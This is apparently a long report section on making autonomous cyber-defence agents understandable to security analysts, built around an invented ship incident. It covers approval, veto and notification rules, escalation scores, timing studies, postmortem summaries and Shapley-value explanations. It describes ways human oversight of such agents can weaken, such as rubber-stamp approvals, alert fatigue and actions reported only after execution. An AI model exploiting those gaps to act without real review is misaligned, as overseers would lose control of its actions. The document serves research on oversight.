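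The National Academies committee describes four kinds of uncertainty, which fit the ship fairly well: uncertainty about the data (did P raise no alert, or did the alert go missing?), its meaning (is P infected?), the future (where will the attacker go?) and the decision (will containment work?). The policy's action probabilities don't measure any of these, so a display needs separate estimates of them.

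Finally, the view should show whether anyone can undo the action, how quickly and at what risk. A simple "undo" button would hide these details, which differ between actions. Reconnecting P ends its isolation, but it does not recover the time lost without propulsion and reopens the attacker's route if P is still infected. Cleaning a machine can be harder to reverse because it may destroy evidence investigators want later.

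### Approval, veto and notification

How an analyst can use a live explanation depends on their authority over the agent's actions. Under an approval rule, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Under a veto rule, it acts when a time limit expires unless a person objects. Under a notification rule, it acts and then reports what it did.

If nobody answers a request for approval, P stays connected, perhaps with the attacker on it, whereas P goes offline if nobody answers a veto notice. With notification, the first action doesn't depend on a reply, but a mistake lasts until somebody notices and reverses it.

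Each rule needs a different explanation. A person approving an action needs the case for and against it, and an estimate of how long the decision can safely wait. A person with a ten-second veto needs the facts most likely to justify stopping the action, such as "ship under way, no alert from P". A person reading a notification needs to know what the action did and the safest way to reverse it.

A security centre can mix notification, approval and veto windows. On the invented ship, notification is probably enough for containing workstation W, which is easy to reverse. Containing P while the ship is under way could justify requiring approval if the attack is slow. If an infection can spread at every step, a veto window is a compromise, but only if the analyst has time to read and judge the notice before the window closes. In harbour, notification might be enough for P as well.

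### C-MADF and its score for calling in a person

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, describes one of the more detailed live interfaces for an automated defender. Their system, C-MADF, learns cause-and-effect relationships from past logs and uses them to build a map of permitted investigation stages. The map stops it from responding drastically to a first alert before gathering evidence. Two policies, a threat-stopping "Blue Team" and a more cautious "Red Team", each pick one of the permitted actions.

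For step 5, the four decision artefacts on C-MADF's screen might look like this:

- **Competing actions:** Blue prefers to contain P, and Red prefers to collect more evidence from it.
- **Evidence for and against:** S was infected and connected to P, but P has raised no alert.
- **Disagreement:** a number measures how far apart the two policies' preferences are.
- **Projected cost and effect:** containment stops propulsion but cuts off the attacker, while waiting keeps the engines running and leaves the route open.

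The system's single reliability score, which the paper calls the Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS), combines three parts:

ETS = w₁ × Clarity + w₂ × Completeness + w₃ × Confidence.

The weights add up to 1. Clarity is higher when a few inputs dominate the decision and when small changes in the inputs don't change the ranking of actions. Completeness is higher when the system has encountered many similar situations and when the evidence is varied. Confidence is higher when the preferred action has a clear lead, its estimated value is stable and the policies agree.

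Clarity and completeness partly conflict, since concentrating on a few inputs raises clarity but lowers completeness. Adding the parts can also hide a serious weakness. For example, with equal weights and invented values of 0.9 for clarity, 0.3 for completeness and 0.9 for confidence, the total is 0.7. This would pass a threshold of 0.65 even though the system has rarely encountered anything like the current situation. The separate limit on disagreement would not help, because both policies could be wrong with high confidence.

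If the score is below its threshold or disagreement is above its limit, C-MADF writes a detailed explanation and hands the decision to a supervisor. The explanation covers the competing hypotheses, the evidence, the alternatives and the risks. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad also describe three bands, in which the system may act alone on high scores, gathers more evidence on middling ones and calls a person for low ones. But their published algorithm has only one score threshold, and it "simulates or executes" the action before calculating the score. If the system has already carried out the action rather than only simulated it, the supervisor is being notified, not asked for approval, although the paper gives the supervisor the final decision. Elsewhere the paper says that strong disagreement suspends execution, so the designers probably intend the supervisor to approve the action.

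To keep such requests to a number an analyst can handle, the paper also proposes grouping related disagreements into one incident thread, ranking them by risk and setting a "fatigue budget", a maximum number of escalations per analyst in a given period. Lower-risk cases would wait for a batched review. That would protect the analyst's attention, but deferring approval leaves the machine exposed unless the system acts without waiting, and then the analyst can only review the action afterwards.

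Nobody has tested the interface on people. The researchers tested how well C-MADF separated attacks from harmless activity in CICIoT2023, a laboratory dataset of network traffic from connected devices. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% for the best of three rival detectors. These figures measure detection and are little evidence of whether a supervisor would make a better decision with the four artefacts on screen. The paper also reports that scores were high when the evidence was strong and the policies agreed, but the score is partly calculated from agreement, so its link with agreement is largely built in. The paper leaves decision time, overrides and perceived mental load for future tests.

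### Experiments on timing

No published experiment seems to have tested how the timing of a defensive agent's explanations affects security analysts. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people used simulated cars, solved puzzles or managed uncrewed vehicles.

In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a self-driving car simulator. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On the other three, it explained its action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within one second afterwards, or explained it beforehand and then asked for permission. A typical explanation was "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."

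Participants rated their trust highest when the explanation came before the action. When the researchers averaged the "before" and "after" drives, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation. Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings either, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that explained its action and then acted. When they ranked the four drives by trust, however, the permission drive did about as well as the "before" drive, and both ranked above the other two. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly.

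The study supports early explanations, but it has two limitations. Each condition used different events, which may account for some of the difference. Analysts also need to catch bad decisions more than they need to feel trust, and the experiment could not show whether early explanations help with this because the car always behaved reasonably.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, did include bad advice. Their online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, each with a short explanation. Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle, while others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. "Before" and "after" here refer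 to the person's decision, whereas in Du and colleagues' study they refer to the car's action.

In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timers on screen or with a countdown for the session and a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Overreliance in the table is the share of poor recommendations that participants followed. Choosing the best medicine scored 1 for accuracy, and choosing the second-best scored 0.5.

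| Advice and time pressure | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no timers | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None, timers | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle, no timers | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
| Shown with the puzzle, timers | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Shown after a first answer, no timers | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
| Shown after a first answer, timers | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

Without timers, showing people the advice at once and showing it after they had answered did not produce significantly different results. With timers, people who saw the advice at once were faster but followed more bad recommendations. Accuracy stayed similar because following good advice quickly also helped. That balance could change on a ship, where wrongly agreeing to stop propulsion may do far more harm than a wrong puzzle answer. An exploratory analysis suggested that the slower method is worth the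 extra time on hard puzzles under time pressure for the participants most prone to overreliance, who scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice at once.

An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off every five minutes. After working under pressure, participants kept up much the same pace when the timers disappeared. Analysts who have just dealt with a run of urgent approvals may also keep up their pace when a decision allows more time. Swaroop and colleagues caution that participants had all the information they needed on screen and nothing serious at stake, unlike in most real work under pressure.

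The format of an explanation also affects how long people take to decide. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw an AI suggestion and decided again. Compared with a suggestion alone, highlighting the important features made the second decision take 1.9 times as long, a bar chart 3.2 times and a written description 4.0 times. People took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it did not. An analyst surprised by step 5 will therefore probably need more time than one who expected it. A paragraph of text is a poor choice for a short veto window.

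More information does not always slow people down. The National Academies committee describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which an AI agent advised operators. Adding the agent's reasoning to a basic display raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. The improvement in rejecting bad advice matters more for an analyst who may have to overrule an agent.

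Studies of automated advice for assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions have produced mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that people used the advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster when they saw more of the reasoning behind it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, greater transparency did not improve accuracy, and participants checked the advice less often. They also stopped taking extra time over high-risk decisions. Analysts who see a clear live display may think they don't need to check the advice.

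### When the agent is faster than the analyst

A defensive agent may act in a fraction of a second, which seems to leave no time for step-by-step explanations. Revell wrote in 2023 that within 10 to 15 years, attacks on defence systems would exceed what people alone could manage. The National Academies committee accepts that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. It also cites Miller's argument that military operators will be too busy to evaluate an AI system in action, so they need to learn about it in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards.

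The objection is largely right about the agent's individual actions. Even the fastest group in the alien experiment needed about 41 seconds per puzzle. At that pace, a person who has to approve every action will either delay the defence or start approving without thinking.

But an action that takes milliseconds can have effects that last for hours. P stays offline until an agent or a person restores it, and in the meantime the analyst may have to warn the bridge, reconnect the controller or take away A's authority to isolate anything else. People make these decisions slowly enough that a live explanation can still inform them, even if it arrives too late to affect the containment.

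The committee also describes a reply from Endsley and the US Air Force, who argue that real-time transparency matters more for systems that keep learning, because what operators learned about them in training will go out of date. This argument is weaker for an agent whose training ends before deployment, because its policy then stays fixed. But the agent can still face situations that the briefing didn't cover. The committee left the dispute for further research.

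A security centre can also slow the agent down where speed matters least. For example, it might let the agent isolate any workstation immediately but make it wait 30 seconds before stopping propulsion while a ship is under way. Analysts could learn the reasons for this rule before an incident, then focus on the few delayed actions during one. However, an attacker who discovers the rule has a reason to target propulsion directly.

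## Postmortem explanations after an incident

By step 7 the ship has its propulsion back, and decisions about the controller no longer have to be made within seconds. Reviewers have different decisions to make after the incident, and they can use material that did not exist when A contained P.

Reviewers know the outcome: the ship lost propulsion for two steps and, as far as anyone can tell, the infection spread no further than P. They may have evidence that turned up later, such as server logs showing that the attacker moved from S to P during step 4. They can also see patterns that span several steps, such as A isolating W at step 2 and neither agent going back to clean it. And they have time to investigate the policy, perhaps by replaying the incident without the alert from S.

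### Who reads a postmortem

The incident manager has to decide whether the agents keep the same authority next time, including whether A can still stop propulsion without asking while the ship is under way. The manager also has to explain the outage to the engineers whose engines stopped, so a short account in terms of services and machines is more useful than one about the neural network.

An auditor has to decide whether the agents and their supervisors stayed within the rules in force at the time. To do this, the auditor needs exact times, the authority each agent held at each step, and some assurance that nobody has edited the log. An auditor may not care why the policy preferred P to C if it had permission to act on either.

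A developer has to decide whether to retrain the policy, restrict it or leave it alone. Developers need the raw observations and feature scores that incident responders found awkward in the BMT study. They also need records from more than one incident, because a single odd action is poor grounds for retraining. They are probably the group most used to reviewing an agent's actions afterwards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, cite earlier research in which developers rarely monitored their coding agents live and relied more on checking the finished work.

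Security teams have long held formal reviews after incidents. The previous edition of NIST's incident response guidance made "post-incident activity" a separate phase at the end of a cycle. That made sense when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition, therefore says that teams should often share lessons as soon as they identify them. It moves the old final phase into a category called Improvement, which collects lessons from detection, response and recovery while they are still going on.

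A postmortem view is therefore sometimes needed before the incident ends. On the ship, the team could review the loss of propulsion as soon as P is running again, while W is still isolated and the attacker's route is only partly understood. A view produced that early should include a date and a list of open questions, because later evidence may change the account.

Nelson and colleagues also make incident handlers responsible for finding root causes. With an automated defender, handlers need to find out both how the attacker got in and why the agent responded as it did. A team can easily find the first cause and think it has finished.

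### Choosing the moments that matter

A seven-step episode is short enough to read in full, but an agent defending an office network for a month might take thousands of steps. Most of those steps would be uneventful, and a postmortem view has to leave out nearly all of them.

One way to choose is HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018 for summarising how a reinforcement learning agent behaves. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets it out, the algorithm scores the importance of each state s, meaning the situation at one time step, as

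I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values of the available actions. If the best action at step 5 has a Q-value of 0.6 and the worst has −0.3, the importance is 0.9, and a wrong choice would greatly reduce the expected reward. If the Q-values at step 7 range only from 0.7 to 0.8, the importance is 0.1, and the choice has little effect on the expected reward.

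The summary holds a fixed number of moments. The algorithm works through the recording, and once the summary is full, it adds a new moment only if that moment is more important than the least important one already there, which it replaces. Each moment includes a few neighbouring steps so that the viewer can follow the action. A month of near-identical emergencies would fill such a summary with repeats, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one if the new moment is more important. This leaves room for moments that are less important but different.

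*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) reports a user study that gives the method some support. People who watched the selected clips of agents playing Pacman correctly ranked the agents by skill. However, judging an agent's skill is quite different from working out what happened in a particular incident.

Using it on the ship would raise two difficulties. The usual kind of critic estimates the value of a state rather than of each action in it, so a designer would have to calculate the Q-values. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this in Pacman by adding an action's immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. With two agents acting at once, the designer would also have to make an assumption about what the other agent does.

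A bigger problem for incident review is that a step's importance score depends on the agent's own estimates. If the agent wrongly rates all its options at some step as about equally good, that step scores close to zero and drops out of the summary, so the reviewer may never see the agent's worst misjudgements.

The score also tends to pick out moments of crisis. In the Pacman examples in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, the important states are those where Pacman is right beside the food or close to a ghost. On the ship, the equivalent might be step 5, when the attacker is already on a controller, but analysts may learn more from step 3, when S raised an alert and stayed connected to both controllers.

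*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes, however, that the definition of importance varies between environments. A security team could require the summary to keep every action on critical equipment and every action on a machine that had raised no alert, whatever the action's score. Step 5 would meet both criteria.

### Turning steps into events

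Instead of dropping steps, an explanation can merge them. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) does this for two agents from CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in which teams submitted agents to defend a simulated network against scripted attackers. The paper simplifies the records of states and actions and tracks each infiltration as an event with a start, an end and a length.

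Applied to the invented incident, the method turns seven steps into an event for each affected machine:

| Machine | Start | End | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Step 1 at the latest | Still open at step 7 | Isolated it, never cleaned it |
| S | Step 3 at the latest | Step 4 | Cleaned it |
| P | Step 4 | Step 6 | Isolated it, cleaned it, restored it |

The table now makes it obvious that the problem with W is unresolved, and an incident manager could read it in half a minute. Event lengths also allow comparisons. Claypoole and colleagues found that the defenders generally cleared an infiltration within one or two time steps of the attacker exploiting a machine.

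They also compared the network's state before and after each action to see what the action had achieved. Certain important actions were ineffective between 40% and 99% of the time, and some were stronger than the situation called for. A reviewer would want to know both, because an agent that wins most of its episodes may still be wasting moves or taking machines out of service unnecessarily, which the final result would not show.

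All of this relied on the simulator, which records exactly when an infiltration began. On a real network, investigators have to infer P's start time from logs, sometimes weeks later and sometimes wrongly, so a postmortem table needs entries such as "step 4, estimated". The researchers also did the analysis themselves and did not test whether anybody else found the events easier to understand.

### CybORGView

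*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a web tool for examining agents trained in CybORG, the simulator behind CAGE Challenge 2. The tool stores an entire training run and offers three plots. The first shows the total reward for each episode, so a developer can see whether training has stabilised. The second shows the sequence of the defender's actions, and the third is a pie chart of how often it used each action.

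The paper presents the tool as a way to analyse action distributions across entire training runs, but only the reward plot covers many episodes. Each of the two action plots shows a single episode that the user picks. To find out whether A often isolates silent controllers, a user would have to open episodes one by one and count. A plot of how often A does this over hundreds of episodes would help a developer decide whether step 5 was a one-off or a consistent strategy. It would be fairly easy to add, since the tool already stores every action.

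A single-episode plot can still show when an agent repeats itself or has stopped using most of its actions. Users can also open any time step to see both sides' actions and the state of each machine.

Tholl and colleagues built their tool for developers, including people who train agents without knowing much about reinforcement learning, and they report no user test. The tool works only after training has finished and doesn't yet support multiple defenders. Claypoole and colleagues analysed agents as researchers, and HIGHLIGHTS is meant to show people how an agent generally behaves. None of the three was designed for an analyst who has to explain a single incident.

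### After-action review for AI

A well-condensed episode still leaves reviewers to work out how to go through it. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, warn that people without a rigorous process assess agents in ad hoc ways, so two assessments of the same agent may differ only because the assessors worked differently. The team, at Oregon State University, adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s and that hospitals, transport services and fire services have since taken up. A facilitator and one or more assessors work through seven steps:

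1. The facilitator defines the domain.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at a decision.
4. An assessor identifies what did happen.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor records what there is to learn from that decision.
7. After the last decision, an assessor records the lessons from all of them together.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for every decision under review. The method is therefore used after the incident, like a postmortem, but it goes through the decisions one at a time, in order, and considers the whole episode only at the end. This is some evidence against treating step-by-step and postmortem views as rival designs.

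The researchers began with small studies. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the earliest, in which 11 people thought aloud while they assessed a game-playing agent and wrote answers to questions on index cards at every third decision. Their reasoning varied with the question. They considered what the agent could do when they were asked what should happen next, and how to get a different result when they were asked for changes.

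Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then ran the main experiment, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, with 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. Participants watched a replay of a reinforcement learning agent playing a two-sided battle game built in StarCraft 2. The replay paused at two decisions. Each time, participants predicted the agent's move, watched it, and then searched an explanation of its reasoning for problems.

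The explanation was part of the agent's search tree, a diagram of the moves it had considered, the situations it predicted would result and its estimated chances of winning. The diagram contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that it would face two enemy units of the same type, but the enemy had only one building that could make that type, and each building makes one unit per round.

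Both groups had the same explanation. The 32 people not using AAR/AI described what the agent had done and then searched as they liked. The 33 using AAR/AI also had to say why they thought the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. They could also label the problems they found.

| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without |
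|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and more people in the AAR/AI group found each of the ten faults. On average, they found about three times as many faults as the other group. The paper's statement that they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault comes from an odds ratio, which makes the gap sound larger than it was.

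That is a large improvement from a few extra questions, but people using the process still missed more than three quarters of the faults, and about four in five of the faults they reported were not real. The researchers think the two-hour sessions were too short. They had also made some faults easier to notice and trimmed the search tree to the parts that contained them, so real faults would probably be harder to find. The AAR/AI group spent longer on the task, although the groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly. Because the questions, the labels and the fixed order were tested together, it is unclear which of them produced the improvement.

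Like these participants, an analyst knows their own field but not machine learning. However, the game agent planned ahead with a search tree, so people could spot when it predicted something the rules forbid. The ship's policies have no such tree, so an analyst could follow the seven steps of the review for the containment of P but would have much less to examine at step 5, where they ask why.

There seems to be no direct replication. *How Far Are We?* (2023) adapted the procedure so that software engineering students could assess ChatGPT's faults consistently, but it did not test the procedure again, and only the students who had used ChatGPT did the assessment.

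Wu and colleagues provide more recent support for structured review, with a different kind of agent. Their tool turns the record of a language-model agent's finished job into a graph of connected steps. Twenty regular users of such agents reviewed jobs like screening CVs or sorting customer reviews, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only the chat, the progress list and the output. They correctly judged whether the job had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. They also remembered more of the agent's main steps, 94% against 78%. People judged correctly mainly when they checked several sources against one another, and the graph seems to have prompted them to look beyond the final output.

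Every job in that study contained an error, so the study can't show whether the graph helps people recognise good work or only makes them more suspicious. An incident manager needs to avoid both trusting an agent that acted badly and distrusting one that acted well. If the manager takes authority away from an agent that acted well, humans will have to handle the next attack, and they respond more slowly.

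*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a software tool for debriefing. After a person and an AI agent work together on a building task in Minecraft, the tool replays the session from both points of view, and the person can question a language model that has the agent's records. The paper also mentions the military practice of classifying each error as one of perception, decision-making or execution, which would suit a SOC. If P had turned out to be healthy, a false alert from S would be a perception error. Isolating P on accurate but weak evidence might be a decision error, and a containment command applied to the wrong machine would be an execution error. Each type needs a different fix, and only a decision error would be a reason to retrain the policy.

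### Hindsight and the infected controller

Reviewers of step 5 know that P was infected, so the containment looks right to them whatever led A to choose it. On a sister ship with the same policy and alerts, but where the attacker never reached P, the agent would have the same observation and be just as likely to isolate the controller. Reviewers would probably restrict that agent, even though they would praise A for the same decision.

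Reviewers should ask how often a controller in that position turns out to be infected. On the earlier figures, leaving an infected controller connected loses 1 and isolating a clean one loses 0.2, so isolation is worthwhile when the chance of infection is above one in six. Suppose that 30 in every 100 silent controllers attached to an infected server are themselves infected. Isolating all 100 causes losses of 70 × 0.2 = 14 and prevents losses of 30, so the agent was right on both ships. If only 5 in 100 are infected, isolating them all causes losses of 19 and prevents losses of 5, so the agent was wrong on both ships, including the one where the controller turned out to be infected. A reviewer can't tell from a single outcome which infection rate is correct.

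Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events and telling some of them how the events ended. Those who were told an ending judged it more likely than those who were not, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. Outcome bias is a related error in judging the quality of a decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported in 1988 that people rated medical decisions and gambles more highly when they turned out well, even though the raters had all the information that the decision-maker had. They were also more willing to let that person make future decisions for them, and an incident manager has to make a similar choice about A. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said no, but outcomes still affected them.

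Even experts may let an outcome affect how they judge a decision. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, anaesthetists reviewed accounts of patient injuries that were identical except for whether the harm was temporary or permanent, and they judged the care more harshly when it was permanent. All these experiments concern decisions by people, but reviewers seem unlikely to avoid this bias when they judge decisions by software.

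The obvious remedy is to separate what was known at each step from what came to light afterwards. For step 5, the display might look like this:

| | Available to A when it acted | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| P | No alert | Infected, as A found by containing it |
| S | An alert at step 3 | Infected, and the attacker's route to P |
| C | No alert | Unknown until somebody inspects it |
| Propulsion | Nothing about whether the ship was under way | Lost for two steps |

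CybORGView's step mode draws the network as the defender perceived it beside the network as it really was. A real SOC doesn't know the network's true state, so its postmortem can only compare the defender's view with what investigators have established so far.

Fischhoff's results suggest that labels alone won't be enough, since people who tried to ignore the outcome could not. It would be safer to hide the right-hand column until the reviewer has written down a verdict. In AAR/AI, participants similarly commit to a prediction before they see the agent's move, although the researchers told both groups at the start that the agent would lose. The analyst who was on watch can't forget how the incident ended either, so a colleague who wasn't there should judge step 5 first.

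In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents recover from mistakes, human reviewers judge each action by the information and policy the agent had at that moment. They answer "unsure" whenever the record does not settle a question. Two reviewers working separately gave the same answers to all 60 questions about ten cases. However, the questions were mostly factual, such as whether the user had agreed to a change. Reviewers would disagree more about whether it was reasonable to isolate a machine.

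Outcomes are still useful across many incidents. With several hundred, a developer can calculate what fraction of silent controllers proved to be infected and compare it with the one-in-six threshold. That fraction will be biased, though, because controllers that the agents left alone, as A left C, have no result in the log unless they later raise an alert. Inspecting a sample of those controllers after each incident would show how often the agents were wrong to leave them alone.

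## Explaining why the agent acted

The network diagram and timeline for step 5 could not show why agent A isolated the propulsion controller P but left the chilled-water controller C alone, so the explanation has to come from the agent's policy.

"Why" can mean several things here. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behaviour (the action it chooses in a given situation) from the outcomes of that behaviour and from predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often failed to separate these, which made its explanations ambiguous or misleading. The distinction helps to sort the methods Revell lists for explaining why an agent acted in ARCD. Shapley values can explain A's behaviour, meaning what pushed it towards containing P. Reward decomposition explains predictions, and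 scenario replay explores outcomes.

### Shapley values for step 5

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players according to what each contributes. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and another holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, including the party with only 2 seats.

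To explain a policy, the inputs take the place of the players and the probability of an action takes the place of the winnings. Suppose that three inputs matter at step 5: the alert on S (s), the link from S to P (l) and the absence of an alert on P (n). Let v(K) be the probability that A contains P when it has only the inputs in the set K. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! (N − |K| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(K with i) − v(K) ],

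where the sum covers every set K that leaves out i, |K| is the number of inputs in that set, and N is the total number of inputs, here 3. The second bracket is the change in probability when i joins the set. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in K come before i.

The calculation needs a probability for every combination of inputs. These are invented:

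| Inputs A has | Probability of containing P |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| s | 0.50 |
| l | 0.20 |
| n | 0.05 |
| s and l | 0.80 |
| s and n | 0.35 |
| l and n | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.60 |

Three inputs can arrive in six orders. In the first order below, the alert on S raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, the link raises it to 0.80, and P's silence then lowers it to 0.60.

| Order | Change from s | Change from l | Change from n |
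|---|---|---|---|
| s, l, n | +0.40 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| s, n, l | +0.40 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| l, s, n | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| l, n, s | +0.45 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| n, s, l | +0.30 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| n, l, s | +0.45 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+0.433** | **+0.183** | **−0.117** |

The averages add up to 0.50, the difference between the probability with all three inputs (0.60) and with none (0.10). Shapley values always add up to this difference. An input that never changes the probability scores zero, and two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score. Since the probability of containing P is only 0.60, chance may also be part of why the agent acted.

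One practical difficulty with the method is that a policy normally can't run with an input missing. Beechey and colleagues describe two common ways to handle this. One averages over the values the missing input tends to take given the known inputs, and the other averages over the values it takes in general, regardless of the known inputs. The choice can change the scores, so a display should state which one was used.

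Filling gaps this way also gives a score of zero to any feature that never varies, however much the policy has learned to rely on it. The cables on a single ship don't move, so the link from S to P would score zero. The example only works if A trained on several ship layouts and receives the connections as an input.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because every extra input doubles the number of combinations. A defender in the CybORG simulator receives 52 bits, which gives about 4.5 quadrillion combinations. SHAP therefore estimates the values. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a separate model to estimate the scores for any situation and action, which could be fast enough for a live display. Explaining outcomes the same way requires another model, trained with the help of the first, and therefore more computation.

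A chart of scores should also have a label showing which output they explain. Developers can apply SHAP to the critic, which estimates future reward, as easily as to the policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by Beechey's team, shows that SHAP scores for the critic explain its predictions, not how well the agent performs.

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied SHAP to defenders in CybORG. For every agent, inputs about the attacker's access to each machine mattered most, followed by those about the attacker's scans. The researchers also tested removing each group of inputs. One agent's average reward fell from about −18 to −781 without the access information and to −45 without the scan information. This is good evidence that the agent generally relied on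 signs of intrusion, but it can't explain a single action like the one at step 5.

The two tests did not fully agree. For another agent, removing the scan information had an especially large effect, although SHAP still ranked access first. The tests may have measured different things, since removing inputs affected the reward over a whole episode. The SHAP charts leave this unclear, because their captions refer to effects on reward but their axes refer to effects on the model's output. Foley and colleagues interpreted the charts themselves and did not test them on users.

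### What the negative score means

The score of −0.117 means that knowing P was silent lowered the probability of containing it by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the six orders. Participants in the BMT study had trouble with negative scores, and this one could be misread in many ways.

The minus sign means that the input made the action less likely, and doesn't describe P's condition. The probabilities of all A's possible actions add up to 1, so an input's scores across those actions must add up to zero. If P's silence made containing P less likely, it must have made another action more likely, such as cleaning W.

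The size of the score is also easy to misread. With the other two inputs but without the information about P's silence, the probability would have been 0.80, which is 20 points higher, not 11.7. The score also doesn't show what A would have done if P had raised an alert, because "unknown" is an average over silence and alerts. Finding that out requires giving the policy an observation with an alert on P.

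A bar chart also hides how inputs combine. Starting from 0.10, the alert on S alone adds 0.40 and the link alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination of a possibly infected server and a route from it to P, but the chart divides this amount between the bars for the two inputs. Most analysts would give the combination as the reason for the action.

Frazer-Nash makes a similar criticism of SHAP and tried an alternative with the company Howard Science. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated mutation and selection, to build an explanation of a black-box model. The method worked in simple cases but did not suit models with several valid outputs for the same input. It is therefore unsuitable for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, the family of algorithms used to train BMT's ship defenders.

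Technical training does not prevent people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), researchers observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about SHAP and a second tool. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur (2024) cites several studies that found misuse and over-trust among both machine learning practitioners and lay users.

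The charts used to explain a model's output can themselves confuse readers. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that SHAP drew long bars even when every contribution was small, because the scale changed from plot to plot. The eight participants who said the charts confused them very much had scored higher on one of the assignments. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, two experts thought SHAP explanations might be "cognitively misleading" and another preferred written text.

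A simpler chart may not solve the problem. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Sokol (2023) found that people were especially likely to over-interpret explanations they found easy, including feature importance. They judged their own understanding well when the explanation contained the answer, but were overconfident when they inferred something it didn't support. None of these studies was about defensive actions. Security staff mostly see SHAP in alert triage, where the score is about whether an event is malicious, not how to respond to it.

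A better display would replace the signs with words that name the action:

| Score | Wording for the analyst |
|---|---|
| s: +0.433 | For containing P: S had raised an alert |
| l: +0.183 | For containing P: S had a connection to P |
| n: −0.117 | Against containing P: P had raised no alert |

Above this, one sentence could summarise the reasons: "A contained P mainly because S had raised an alert and was connected to P, although P itself had raised no alert." The bars should keep the same scale at every step, and developers can click to see the exact scores. The wording would still need testing with analysts.

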